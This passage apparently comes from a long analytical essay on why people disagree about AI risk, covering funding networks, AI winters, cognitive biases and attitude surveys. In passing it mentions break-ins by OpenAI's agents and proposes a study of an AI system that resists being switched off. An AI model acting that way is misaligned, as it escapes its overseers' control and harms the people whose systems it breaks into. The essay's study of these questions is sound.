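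| Link | What joins them | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and CSET | $97 million in grants | Which subjects CSET can afford to study |
| Moskovitz and Anthropic | An investment | A wish for Anthropic to succeed |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Marriage | Shared information and perhaps shared opinions |
| Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | They once shared a home | Acquaintance |
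| Moskovitz's software company, Asana, and OpenAI | A director who sits on both boards | Shared information |

Maps usually show these five connections as identical lines, so a reader who sees a line between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic cannot tell whether it stands for money, friendship or a board seat. Without arrows, the lines also don't show who could have influenced whom. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI the next year, so money went in both directions.

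Nearly any active field will look like a tight network, because connections multiply quickly. Suppose a field has 300 organisations, each linked to just six others. Starting from one organisation, a researcher can reach six others in the first step, up to 30 more in the second and up to 150 more in the third. By the fourth, the researcher can reach almost the whole field. A shared funder makes the field look even tighter. If an analyst links every pair of organisations that have the same donor, a donor with 20 grantees produces 190 links, even if none of the 20 has had any contact with another.

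Maps that show sums of money can also count the same dollar more than once. Open Philanthropy granted CSET $97 million. An analyst who added up what every node spent would count this money once when Open Philanthropy gave it away and again when CSET paid its researchers, for a total of $194 million, overstating the network's funding by $97 million.

The maps also lack a comparison. A map of malaria research would probably have the Gates Foundation near its centre, but that wouldn't show that malaria isn't real. A better comparison is a map of the industry's side of the AI debate, which would link Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman to Leading the Future, and Leading the Future to Build American AI. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, complained in the New York Post story about the Bull Moose report that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting AI doom. Sacks has started his own AI super PAC.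 These links are as real as those on the other map, but they don't show that Leamer or Sacks is wrong.

The map's wording also affects how readers see the funding. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, published in an academic book, describes much the same funders and grantees as a "philanthropic ecosystem". Campos founded an AI safety organisation, so he has reason to prefer the friendlier term. Neither "ecosystem" nor "industrial complex" is evidence of why the people on the map believe what they do.

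### Buying, choosing and amplifying beliefs

Funders might choose recipients who already agree with them, or they might change what recipients think. Communities raise the same question of selection or socialization. Funders might also just help recipients reach more people. Grant records would look the same in each case.

Politico found some evidence that Open Philanthropy chose people who agreed with it. Open Philanthropy and Horizon both denied screening fellows for their beliefs. But Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The fellowship therefore probably attracted people already interested in such risks, though the document does not show that it turned others away.

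Public First clearly chose politicians who agreed with it. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California had each worked on state AI laws before Public First helped elect them to Congress. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had little record on AI, so they are a better test of whether money changes minds. Early signs suggest it often does not. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation, which the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it supported most, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California came closer to the network's position by stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

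Money might still affect politicians who say nothing. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of working on AI safety at all. A researcher could test this by comparing how many AI bills lawmakers sponsored before and after Bores's defeat. If the threat worked, sponsorship should have fallen most among those who faced a competitive primary, whatever their earlier views.

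The claim that organised effort amplified concern about AI risk is easier to believe, because even some beneficiaries think it did. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism conference in October 2026, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He had been skeptical when AI became one of the movement's main causes. His account supports Sacks's view that organised effort spread the concern, but Brandes thinks it drew attention to a real danger.

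Sacks's larger claim, that donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI, is weaker. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. But voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and HR NEWS attributes much of that opposition to electricity bills. Grants for research on superintelligence would not explain opposition to nearby data centers.

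The collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, in November 2022 offers a better test of whether money sustains concern about AI risk. His Future Fund had promised grants to people who worked on AI risk, and many of them lost the money for reasons unrelated to AI, while Open Philanthropy's grantees kept theirs. Researchers could compare what the two groups wrote about AI in the following years. ChatGPT came out the same month FTX collapsed, but both groups saw it, so it should not bias the comparison. If grants had sustained their concern, those who lost them should have become less worried than those who kept them.

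Leading the Future's difficulties could provide a similar test on the other side. It received no donations in the third quarter of 2026, and if it shrinks, some of the consultants, advertisers and advocates it pays will lose that income. Those who keep opposing AI regulation without pay probably already believed in the cause.

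## Memories of past AI failures

Funders have lost patience with AI twice since the 1950s, and researchers have lost grants and standing. Some researchers use these AI winters to explain skepticism about AI risk. On this account, people who saw their field suffer for promising too much learned to distrust grand forecasts. They see warnings about superintelligence as more of these forecasts, which could perhaps bring on another AI winter.

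Memories of past failures might lead veterans of the field to expect big predictions about AI to fail, which would shape their beliefs. Or veterans might play down superintelligence to protect the field's reputation, as Baum suspected, which would at first affect only what they say.

### Two collapses

AI became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its early researchers predicted far more than they could deliver. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, notes that a 1966 report described machine translation as a failure. In 1973 James Lighthill, a British mathematician, published a critical report on AI, and the British Science Research Council then sharply cut its support for the field. According to Senator, the first AI winter lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980.

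Funding for AI returned with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing an illness. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in them. But the programs were unreliable outside the narrow area their rules covered, could not learn, and were expensive to maintain. Cheaper general-purpose computers also overtook the specialized machines built to run expert systems. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, the market for those machines collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI in 1988. The second AI winter lasted until the mid-1990s.

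### The warning of 1984

Some researchers worried about a second AI winter before it happened. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on whether expectations had risen too high. Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He imagined that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, every start-up would fail, and everybody would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid the word AI. He called this the "AI Winter", a name others were already using. He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened within roughly five years.

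Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, adding that even fifty years might not be enough. If he meant programs that handle ordinary language, one of his group's main subjects, he was too pessimistic, because chatbots were doing much of this within forty years.

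Other panelists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected government funding to continue. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon thought customers with false hopes would become better informed rather than turn away. After the collapse that followed, researchers had good reason to distrust such reassurance.

Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, was the panelist who spoke about fear. He had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public, and found their fears as exaggerated as their hopes. People worried about surveillance, losing their jobs, and becoming cogs in a machine. He told researchers not to dismiss these people as neurotic and to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". Schank, who spoke next, said that what big business believed mattered and what the public believed did not, because disappointed company presidents would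 complain to senior officials.

Schank's remark shows how the threat of an AI winter makes researchers think about funders. But the panelists expected the collapse to come from products that did not work, and did not suggest that warnings about dangerous AI would cause one. A researcher who treats such warnings as a threat to funding is therefore applying the lesson of the 1980s to a different kind of forecast.

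### Comfortable scientists in 2009

In 2008 AAAI, by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The members included Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel treated Kurzweil's utopia and the fear of catastrophe as similar "radical" views, as one would expect of people who distrust every grand forecast. It suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists".

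Horvitz and Selman did not mention the AI winters. The closest they came was to say that AI scientists openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace, given hopes and expectations over the years". They used this to explain why AI differed from genetic engineering in 1975, when biologists faced a sudden advance. They gave few other reasons for the panel's comfort, and people worried about AI risk complained at the time that they could find no published justification for it.

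The disappointing pace of AI progress soon picked up. In 2012 researchers made a breakthrough in computer vision with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and in 2017 others introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This removes the one reason for comfort that Horvitz and Selman spelled out, though it does not refute the panel's doubts about loss of control.

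### What the association published in 2025

The clearest statement of the theory is in AAAI (2025), the association's long report on the future of AI research. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, and Stuart Russell led its chapter on ethics and safety. They wrote that after the AI winters the field "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and that philosophers such as Bostrom took over the speculating. The fear of losing control of AI, they added, then clashed with academics' general aversion to speculation.

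Russell has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation of his colleagues' calm, and the chapter offers no data to support it. But veterans who disagree with him tell a similar history. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who has long dismissed fears of malevolent AI, led another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. According to that chapter, "All hype bubbles eventually burst", and this has led to AI winters over the decades. It contrasts people "who have worked in AI for decades" with others "quite new to the field", whose public claims it describes as out of line with reality.

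The 2009 panel was skeptical about loss of control, but in 2025 Conitzer and Russell called it the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than people. Seven of the 2009 members listed by AAAI, including Etzioni, also sat on the 2025 panel, and some may have changed their minds. But Russell was not on the earlier panel, so the difference may only reflect who wrote the 2025 chapter.

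The association also surveyed 475 people, about a fifth of them students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* notes that most were academics. The best-known result, which the AI Now Institute cited, is that 76% doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. TechSpot presented this as the view of all 475, but respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 36% answered the questions on hype, for example, so the 76% may be a share of a smaller group.

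The respondents' doubts about scaling are also a poor measure of skepticism about AI risk. TechSpot quotes Russell himself criticising "the vast investments in scaling". Someone can think that today's methods will fall short and still fear whatever replaces them, or fear what today's methods can already do. The flaws Mythos found and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, both after the report, are reasons for the second fear. The respondents may still be right about scaling, especially since companies have changed their training methods as well as added computing power.

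Among the 36% who chose this topic, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality, and 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to choose the topic.

### Does the memory predict skepticism?

If AI winters cause skepticism, researchers who worked through one should be more skeptical than newcomers. Drew McDermott's remark about who felt uneasy in 1984 and Brooks's contrast both fit this, but they are impressions. A survey that recorded when each researcher entered the field would be much better evidence.

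*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and found that slightly more worried most about hype than about existential risk. The study tested whether people's main worries varied with gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, and opinion of the public's knowledge. It did not test age or length of career. AAAI could compare the students in its survey with the other respondents, but if a fifth of those who answered the hype questions were students, that is only about 34 people.

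Even a clear difference by age might not come from memories of past failures, because older people may be more skeptical of new things in general. Comparing countries could help separate the two explanations. Britain cut AI funding after Lighthill's report, so if those memories matter, researchers who trained there in the 1970s should be more skeptical than people of the same age from countries that kept funding the field.

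People can also inherit the memory of past failures. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post, says that much of the 1984 transcript could have come from 2019 and that it described the feelings of many AI researchers. Senator, however, finds "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and busts among people now discussing language models. If he is right, the winters cannot explain much of younger researchers' skepticism.

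A larger problem is that the same experience can lead to either concern or skepticism. Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, and both became concerned about AI risk. Enthusiasts had overpromised, but experts had also been wrong to write off neural networks. A researcher who remembers the experts' mistake may distrust confident predictions that AI will never do something.

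Even a researcher who mainly wants to avoid another AI winter might come to fear AI. Senator worries that companies racing one another will release systems without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, which would lead to heavy regulation and cuts to research funding.

The AI winters also explain little about the other skeptics. Andreessen's promises for AI are the kind of forecast that veterans of the winters learned to distrust, and Mitchell's objection concerns harms that have already happened. Distrust of hype explains at most the research skeptics, and if it does, they should doubt the industry's promises as much as Yudkowsky's warnings.

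### Bias or evidence?

The AI winters are good evidence about how reliable forecasters are. If researchers make grand predictions whether or not a breakthrough is near, a grand prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the grantee's concern in the invented example above. Someone who concludes from past wrong predictions that superintelligence must be far away needs other evidence.

The failures are also some evidence that the problem is hard, though two cases are not many. A rough rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates probabilities from short records by adding one to the number of times something has happened, adding two to the number of chances it had, and dividing the first total by the second. By this rule, two busts in two booms give a probability of 3/4 that the present boom will end in a bust. But a bust would not show that AI was harmless. Senator points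 out that the internet transformed the world after the hype of the late 1990s.

Past AI winters also don't show when a bust will come. Brooks's chapter and Senator both use the "hype cycle", a curve from the consulting firm Gartner on which expectations peak, crash and slowly recover. The chapter cites Gartner's November 2024 estimate that generative AI had just passed the peak, but Senator, writing after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, thought it was just approaching it.

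It is more informative to ask why the earlier systems failed and whether the same causes are at work now. Expert systems depended on people writing down knowledge by hand. Language models learn it from text, so that bottleneck has gone. Other problems look similar. Many expert systems disappointed the companies that bought them, and Senator cites a claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. Skeptics who argue that today's models share a particular weakness with expert systems are giving evidence, because they would have to reconsider if the weakness disappeared, whereas saying only that they have heard all this before is a response they could give whatever the new systems could do.

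### The memory of being dismissed

People who feared AI early remember that many academics treated them as a fringe group, and that AI systems then improved much faster than those academics had expected. Conitzer and Russell wrote that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with plain English statements, such as one telling it to prefer whatever a peaceful, ethical and wise person might say.

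This memory is a good reason to discount experts' reassurance, particularly about how soon AI will be able to do something. But people can also conclude too much from it. Being right that AI would improve quickly does not show that anyone will lose control of it. People may also remember the forecasts that came true better than the ones that did not. Brooks's chapter describes a forecast that failed. Social scientists studied how to help truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive in the predicted time.

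People can also exaggerate the mockery when they retell it. One person who knew the 2009 panel's report only by hearsay believed it said, roughly, that some people think powerful AI might be dangerous but it isn't. The panel actually wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted the idea of an intelligence explosion studied properly. Someone who answers a new objection by recalling that the experts laughed last time is relying on memory as much as the veteran who has heard it all before.

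Both sides could check their memories against a public record of dated predictions. In the 2025 survey, support for building one was either 59% or 69% (the published figures do not add up), compared with 78% for fact-checking exaggerated claims about AI. Fact-checking would mostly catch people who promise too much, but a record of predictions could also catch experts who said something would not happen.

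## Cognitive biases as explanations

One cognitive bias is remembering forecasts that came true better than those that failed. People concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it have each used psychological research on such biases to explain the other group's views.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviewed several decades of experiments on cognitive biases for people who have to estimate the chance of a global disaster. He also used them to explain why so few people do anything about such dangers. But in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker used some of the same research to explain why people worry too much.

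### What each side sees in the other

The table pairs the commonest accusations. Some come from Yudkowsky and Pinker, and the rest are common in the wider dispute.

| Bias attributed to the concerned | Bias attributed to skeptics | What both are about |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: a disaster seems likely because vivid examples come to mind | Normalcy bias: a disaster seems unlikely because life has always gone on as usual | How easily people can imagine the event |
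| Negativity: bad news gets more attention than good news | Wishful thinking: people demand stronger proof of unwelcome conclusions | How people treat unwelcome news |
| Conjunction fallacy: a long chain of events sounds likelier because it is detailed | Absurdity heuristic: a conclusion sounds unlikely because it is strange | How the story sounds |
| A wish to matter: living in the last days makes one's life important | Scope neglect: a billion deaths hardly feel worse than a thousand | How people respond to enormous stakes |
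| Anxiety or trauma: old pain makes the future look terrible | "Heads in the sand": the thought is too dreadful, so people refuse to believe it | What people do with fear |

Pinker's explanation is partly that people estimate small probabilities by imagining scenarios. The more ways they can imagine things going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will. He also thinks that commentators look serious when they warn of doom, while calmer ones look naive. In another essay, he notes that asthma kills thousands of Americans a year and tornadoes only dozens, but people think tornadoes are more dangerous. He suspects that television is the reason.

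He concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real, and he gives separate reasons for doubting the danger from AI. One is that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because the two evolved together in humans, whereas a designed intelligence could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Whether this argument is sound doesn't depend on whether people have watched films about killer robots.

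Yudkowsky also complains that journalists mention *The Terminator* as if its events had happened once and might happen again. But he thinks films can also make people too calm, since in most of them somebody saves the world.

Some of these biases explain less than they seem to. Scope neglect, for example, could lead someone to give human extinction low priority, but it cannot explain why LeCun thinks extinction unlikely. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 when people heard that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. Someone with the same bias may care little more about human extinction than about a bad earthquake.

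Wishful thinking could affect estimates of likelihood. Yudkowsky cites a 2000 study in which researchers gave people new information about the benefits or the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that a technology was more beneficial also came to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. This pattern fits industry optimists, who expect much good and little harm from AI. It also fits Yudkowsky's own early enthusiasm for AI, when he expected more good from it than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. The same habit could lead someone who dislikes AI companies to overrate the danger and underrate the benefits. The pattern does not fit Amodei, who expects both enormous benefits and serious danger.

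### Chains of assumptions and extreme odds

Pinker accuses people who fear AI of the conjunction fallacy when he complains that they pile up dubious assumptions. In the best-known experiment on this fallacy, 88 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of these, 89% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

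A detailed story of an AI takeover may seem too likely for the same reason. If it needs seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the chance that all seven happen is about 48%, but people tend to guess higher. They also tend to underestimate the chance of events that can happen in several ways. If there are seven independent routes to a disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Yudkowsky adds that a detailed reassurance can have the same problem as the takeover story if it depends on several safeguards all working.

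So whether the fallacy counts against the concerned or the skeptics depends on whether an AI catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together or only one of several. That is a question about AI, and studying psychology can't answer it. The accusation is still useful, because accusers have to list the steps they doubt.

Overconfidence is a problem for particular people in both camps. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Yudkowsky's present 99.5% chance of catastrophe amounts to odds of 199 to 1, and Narayanan's "literally zero" leaves no room for error. The study didn't test forecasts about a new technology, but it's hard to see why people would be better at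 those. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky admitted that he had once given a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, and he called that statement "complete gibberish".

### Wanting to matter, and being afraid

Pinker quotes the writer Eric Zencey, who saw a "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because people who live in the last days feel that their lives have historical meaning. That may be true of some safety researchers. But an executive who thinks he is building the most important invention in history can enjoy the same feeling without fearing extinction. A wish to matter makes it attractive to believe that AI is momentous, but it does not favour either camp's view of whether AI is dangerous.

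A writer on a rationalist forum has offered a more personal explanation. The writer suggests that many very clever people suffered some pain before they could speak, and that it still affects how they see reality. On this account, predicting that AI will kill everyone is the only way they can express that pain. The writer denied that this was Bulverism and hoped to name signs that would show in a few years whether the theory was right, which few people who explain their opponents' beliefs offer to do.

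One reply was that people outside the rationalist community also predict the danger, and that trauma among some rationalists cannot make those people's arguments wrong. Another was that the theory encourages people to distrust their own perception. If a person's denial of trauma counts as a symptom of it, nothing the person says can count against the theory. Few people can remember what happened before they could speak, so interviews would not settle the matter. To support the theory, a researcher would need childhood records showing more early hardship among concerned people than among skeptics who do similar work.

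In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing described a motive for believing that machines cannot think. The objection he called "heads in the sand" is that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot do it. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. He said it called for consolation more than refutation.

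Turing's objectors and the traumatised forecasters are both supposed to feel dread, but the objectors deny that what they dread can happen, while the forecasters insist that it will. Dread may affect different people in these two ways, but then a critic cannot predict what someone will believe about AI from knowing only that they are frightened.

### Availability against normalcy

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the availability bias in 1973. They asked people whether an English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people chose the first, because words that begin with R are easier to recall, but R is more common in third place. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found similar mistakes about causes of death. People thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly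 thought murder killed more people than diabetes. In a follow-up study, these errors correlated strongly with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death (0.85 and 0.89).

Yudkowsky's chapter discusses normalcy bias using field research and a related experiment. The geographer Robert Kates studied people who lived and worked on flood plains and concluded in 1962 that they were "prisoners of their experience". The worst flood they remembered seemed to limit how bad they thought a flood could be. In 1969 Bibb Latané and John Darley reported an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a room where people were sitting. Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three people who knew nothing of the experiment sat together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When one person sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who ignored the smoke, that person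 reported it 10% of the time.

In Latané and Darley's smoky room experiment, participants saw that the accomplices in the room were calm and decided that nothing was wrong. Machine learning researchers whose colleagues are calm about AI may do the same. But the experimenters had told the accomplices to stay calm. If the accomplices had run out instead, the participants would presumably have followed, and someone in an AI safety reading group might become alarmed in the same way.

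These effects are all real, and they are easy to apply to the AI dispute. Fear of AI can be attributed to availability bias, because people have seen too many films about it, and skepticism to normalcy bias, because people have never lived through an AI disaster. The two explanations are just as easy to swap. A skeptic may be thinking of the Y2K bug, a flaw in how old computer programs stored dates, which many people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. Pinker, who emphasizes this example, says that the world spent a hundred billion dollars on preparations and that countries that did little had no problems either. Someone who doubts AI risk because this vivid false alarm comes readily to mind has availability bias. Normalcy bias, the assumption that things will go on as they have, can also lead a person to fear AI, if he assumes that it will keep improving as it has every year.

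If one bias can explain concern about AI risk and another can explain skepticism, naming the matching bias after hearing what somebody believes adds nothing. Yudkowsky warned that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error", and advised readers to find the factual mistakes before looking for psychological ones.

### Measuring the bias in individuals

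Experiments like these show that most people have these biases, so an explanation that relies on one easily passes the first of the four tests. It has trouble with the third. A bias that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why Hinton is worried and LeCun is not, unless some people have it more strongly than others and those people tend to be on one side.

To test whether a cognitive bias explains people's views on AI risk, a researcher could measure the bias on a subject unrelated to AI. For availability bias, participants could estimate how many people die from murder, tornadoes, asthma and diabetes. Their score would be the amount by which they overestimated the causes that make the news.

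To test for normalcy bias, the researcher could show participants a river's highest level in each of the past 20 years and ask how likely the river is to exceed all of them in the next 20. If the climate and the river stay the same, the answer is 50%, because the highest level in 40 years is as likely to come in the second half as in the first. People who answer 10% are treating the highest level so far as a limit on future floods.

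The researcher would then ask the same people how likely an AI catastrophe is. If availability causes concern, people with high scores on the first task should be more worried than people of similar knowledge with low scores. If normalcy bias causes skepticism, people with high scores on the second task should be less worried. Either result would be evidence about what causes these views, but would not show which group was right about AI. If neither score predicted anything, people would have less reason to accuse each other of these biases.

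Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was not yet an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be. Some later research partly fills this gap. *From Locus of Control to Fear* compared fear of AI among young Arab adults with their intolerance of uncertainty and how far they felt in control of their lives. This is the right kind of measurement because it looks for a trait and an attitude in the same person. But the participants answered only once, so the researchers could not tell whether the traits or the fear came first. Also, 74% of the participants were women who had joined online. Fear of AI is also different from thinking it will cause a catastrophe, since someone may be afraid of losing a job, or may calmly estimate a 20% chance of extinction.

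Another approach is to show people vivid stories and measure the effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports experiments in which some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read five about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers did not find the distraction that present-harm critics complain of. The same design can test availability by comparing how likely the first group and the control group think a catastrophe is. A higher estimate in the first group would show that stories can influence opinion, but not necessarily through bias, because headlines also contain information. A reader who learns for the first time that eminent scientists are worried might reasonably become more worried.

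### The bias blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) showed in *The Bias Blind Spot* that asking people whether they are biased does not work, because people tend to see less bias in themselves than in others. They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, who rated how strongly each applied to themselves and to the average American on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Other students also rated themselves less biased than their own classmates, by a smaller margin. They claimed no such advantage in procrastination or fear of public speaking, which people can hardly help noticing in themselves.

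In a second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them (87%) came out better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, but only 19 of the 79 admitted they might have done so. Most of the others said their ratings were accurate, and a few thought they had been too modest. Some were no doubt right, but 87% of a group cannot be better than its typical member.

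A third study comes closest to an argument between two camps. Pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter told one student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs also thought their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a 7-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.57). When the researchers asked whether each opinion was "self-protective", the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

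*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main causes of the blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias by examining their own thoughts, where it cannot usually be seen. They also believe that they see the world as it is, so they assume that something is wrong with anyone who sees it differently. If this is right, Yudkowsky and Pinker can each be sincere in finding bias mainly on the other side. Sincerity is therefore no evidence that people in either camp are unbiased, and neither is their confidence that they have checked themselves for bias.

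### A test that treats both sides alike

American liberals and conservatives accuse each other of bias in much the same way. For *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website and found that supporters of each party thought the other party's average supporter was substantially more biased. They then combined the results of 51 experiments, with 18,815 participants, to see whether either party was right.

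All the experiments gave people two nearly identical pieces of information, one that suited their politics and one that did not. In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The studies used the same methods but reached opposite results, and people on average thought a study was better when they liked its result. In another experiment, Democrats and Republicans both preferred the same welfare policy when they believed their own party in Congress supported it.

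Ditto and colleagues measured the bias as a correlation, where 0 means no bias, and found 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The average difference within each experiment was 0.009, too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers calculated that either side might be somewhat more biased than the other on particular topics.

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that earlier researchers found equal bias because they had picked topics likely to produce similar bias on both sides. They also argued that the experiments did not measure bias, because it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes. For example, a doctor who reads that sugar pills cure cancer is right to suspect the study.

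Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration and global warming, which are not obscure, and that most of the experimenters were not trying to compare the two sides. They answered the second objection by saying that prior beliefs should affect a person's conclusion, but that a study's quality should depend mainly on how the researchers did it.

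Suppose a skeptic gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and then sees an experiment whose result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By the rule for updating odds, he should move to about 9%, and after three independent experiments of this kind to about 91%. If he dismisses each experiment because its conclusion is absurd to him, he will stay at 1% however many there are. Someone who starts at 90% and dismisses every reassuring experiment will likewise stay at 90%. Baron and Jost are right that some suspicion of surprising results is reasonable, so experiments in which people rate studies cannot measure exactly how much of the difference in ratings is bias. They can still show whether one side's ratings depend more on a study's result than the other side's do.

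The design would suit the AI dispute. Concerned and skeptical researchers would read about an invented experiment on whether an AI system resists being switched off. Half of each group would read that the system resisted and half that it did not, with every other detail the same, and all would rate the quality of the method. A second version could attribute the same proposed safety rule to Bengio for some readers and to Andreessen for others.

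The main difficulty is finding enough people. If each person read one version and the bias were as strong as in politics, a researcher would need about 130 people on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. Distinguishing a bias of 0.2 on one side from 0.3 on the other would take nearly 1,400 people on each side. Field's survey probably included only seven safety researchers. Baron and Jost's objection about topics would apply here too, so the invented experiments should come from both camps, and each camp should agree before the study begins that the other's experiments are fair.

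## Political identity, worldview and other predictors in surveys

Psychologists can test liberals and conservatives for bias because most people already know which they are. Surveys can show whether party, values, age or employer correlates with people's views on AI. Pollsters call these traits predictors because they help in guessing a person's answers, but a predictor need not be a cause. Grey hair, for example, predicts owning a landline telephone but doesn't cause it.

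### Values and the public

O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 US adults in the spring of 2021, before ChatGPT. They also surveyed 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in technology. Everyone rated their agreement with four statements on each of four values:

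- Individualism: people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism: groups divided by race, gender, wealth or power should be more equal.
- Risk aversion: it is better to avoid small risks, even at the cost of larger benefits.
- Techno-skepticism: new technology is worrying, and the people who develop it have doubtful motives.

The first two come from the cultural theory of risk, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982. On this theory, people fear the dangers that threaten the kind of society they prefer. An individualist would tend to play down a danger that calls for regulation, which might help explain the industry optimists.

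The four values predicted attitudes to AI. Age, sex, income, politics and other personal details explained 11% of the variation in whether members of the public thought AI would benefit society, and adding the values raised the figure to 26%. For support for "careful management" of AI it rose from 9% to nearly 24%, and for support for government regulation from 8% to 20%.

Techno-skeptics were less willing to see AI used, and individualists were more willing. Unexpectedly, egalitarians and risk-averse people were also more willing, although both groups tend to distrust other new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies.

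One of the techno-skepticism statements was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Agreeing with it comes close to expressing concern about AI risk, so techno-skepticism partly measures the attitude it is supposed to predict. The survey also did not ask about catastrophe, and a person can want AI managed carefully because of biased hiring software while thinking the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd.

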